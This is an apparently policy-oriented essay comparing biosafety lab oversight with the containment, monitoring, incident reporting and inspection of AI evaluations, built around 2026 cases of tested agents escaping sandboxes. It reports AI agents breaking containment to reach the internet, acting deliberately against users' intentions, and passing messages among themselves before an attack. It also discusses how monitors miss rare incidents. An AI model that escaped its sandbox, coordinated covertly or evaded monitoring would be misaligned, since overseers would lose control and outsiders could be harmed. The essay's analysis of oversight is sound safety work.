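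Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers locked down their systems quickly but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. The record before August supports this. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually only used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the new monitors have closed the gap, because the companies have published little about how often their monitors miss something.

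### Checks on outside laboratories

An American laboratory needs federal authorisation before sending a select agent to another laboratory, and the recipient must be registered to hold it. The rules do not cover killed samples, which is how US military laboratories came to ship live anthrax that they believed was dead.

AI developers made a similar mistake with Irregular. They gave it models with reduced safeguards, believing the test environment was offline, but nobody confirmed this before the tests began. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its own security from April 2026, and at one point moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It later wrote that this effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

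Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
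- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions. For example, a prompt should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. If a model has been told that it is offline and then reaches a website, it has reason to conclude that the website is fake, as Mythos 5 did with PyPI. An instruction still applies even if the tester has misconfigured the network.

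OpenAI responded more slowly on outside testing. On 4 August it promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access and hears about incidents. The rules it published later that month mostly cover its own systems. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* advises anyone running such tests, but following its advice is not a licence condition.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm is adding layers of containment, having people review more of what models do, and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It will also recheck the names of fictional companies before each run, since someone may register a matching website after the test is built. It promised a white paper on best practice for the whole industry. As of 3 November the paper had not appeared, and EconoTimes reported that Irregular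 had given no publication date.

A registered laboratory can lose its permission to hold select agents, whereas an AI testing firm needs no permission to do its work. Customers can stop hiring the firm, but that is a weak penalty when four of the largest developers use the same one and few other firms do this work.

### Incident reporting

American laboratories must notify the government immediately if they lose or release a select agent. Lipsitch and Inglesby used these mandatory reports to estimate infection rates, but the system depends on laboratories complying. Texas A&M University did not report a worker's 2006 Brucella infection until about a year later, after the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. The government then suspended the university's select-agent research.

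AI incidents have no common timetable for disclosure. Irregular says it told four developers in late July about what it considers a single issue, but Constantin notes that the public learned of it in stages over seven weeks. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google did not confirm its case until September.

Irregular had an understandable reason to wait, because its customers were still investigating and notifying victims. But when a testing firm lets its customers speak first, the slowest customer determines when the public gets a full account. The laws in California and the EU require reports of some serious incidents, but neither clearly covers every break-in during a test.

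In a letter to Meta on 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked who at Meta could approve a test with reduced safeguards, whether anyone had monitored the test live, and whether Meta had notified a federal agency. A biological laboratory could answer most of these questions from its biosafety committee's records.

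The letter's account of what happened is less reliable. It refers to the models' "successful efforts" to get online, although Meta's model had a connection that somebody had left open. The letter is also only one senator's request, so it created no standard.

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) aims to develop practices with companies that could later inform formal technical standards, though the institute says it is not trying to mandate anything. Biology also began with voluntary practice. The Asilomar scientists wrote their principles before the US government issued guidelines and made compliance a condition of research funding. AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so governments would need another way to enforce a standard.

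METR wants developers to record incidents systematically, including those that do no harm outside the company. Its *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such a log would be the closest AI equivalent to Canada's exposure reports, which show many near misses for every infection. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and a shared log might have shown the people responding in July that the problem was more than a software flaw.

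### Inspection and investigation

Federal inspectors visit American laboratories before registering them to hold select agents, and again at each renewal, at least every three years. Inspection works less well when the inspector has conflicting interests. At Pirbright, the government department that licensed and inspected the site was also a major customer of the research institute there. After the 2007 escape, a review recommended giving the job to Britain's workplace safety regulator.

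AI developers now admit outside inspectors voluntarily. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements for four AI research organisations to serve as embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the review that METR finished in October, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether.

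The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, however, because examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot dismiss them over their findings. An AI company could end or decline to renew its arrangement with outside investigators. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that their wish to be invited back had influenced some of their drafting. Pirbright's inspectors had a different conflict of interest, but in both cases the reviewers had something to lose by being too harsh.

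Much of the work also falls to a single nonprofit, METR. It is an embedded assessor at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is investigating Anthropic's July incidents, and helped investigate OpenAI's. UK AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review an incident at AISI itself. METR's reports have been critical, so there is no sign that it has become lenient, but its blind spots could now affect the scrutiny of most of the field.

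A particular accident calls for its own investigation, because routine inspection is not designed to explain it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks the most serious cases require independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. They would try to establish what drove the agent's behaviour, whether training had encouraged it, and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause.

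To do that, they would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing narrower findings first.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack met only part of this standard. The outside team could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI itself examined the model's training.

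### Realism and the burden on testers

Stricter containment can make a test too artificial, and its results may then be wrong. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, since real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. A developer relying on that result might release the model with safeguards that are too weak. UK AISI had allowed internet access for the same reason.

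In many tests, the model needs only a small part of the internet. UK AISI's agents were supposed to download tools, and a store of approved tools would have been enough. For high-risk work, OpenAI uses stored web content instead of a live connection. In the institute's later Zero Energy test, a simulated network was hard enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next.

Where a live connection is necessary, Anthropic proposes deciding case by case whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. That seems the right condition. The extra realism in UK AISI's July test came partly from involving real people who had not agreed to take part, and a tester would not normally let human security staff practise on strangers to get a better measurement.

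Monitoring is difficult in these tests because hacking is what the model is supposed to be doing. Irregular says that most existing monitors flag legitimate actions too, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Suppose a monitor caught every real incident but also wrongly flagged 1% of runs. With one incident in 10,000 runs, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real one:

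0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100

False alarms on 1% of runs would annoy customers of a public product, but they matter little in a test, where the monitor can end the flagged runs. The main danger is that the monitor might stop the most inventive attempts and make the model look weaker. Testers could check for this by reviewing the runs that it ended.

The burden on independent evaluators is a stronger objection. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and its chief executive cited time pressure when he explained the July mistake. Anthropic now wants testers to probe each sandbox at length, confirm that every task can be solved and monitor the runs live. A well-funded firm might manage this, but a university group might give up testing such models, which would leave developers with fewer outside critics. Anthropic is also setting the rules for tests of its own models.

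Developers could reduce the burden by giving testers more time, which would only delay the release. They could also lend evaluators a ready-made sandbox, but evaluators would then depend on a developer's equipment to judge that developer's model. A sandbox run by a government institute or shared between evaluators would avoid that problem. But unless someone independent inspected it regularly, it would have the same weakness as Irregular's environment, where one mistake affected four developers.
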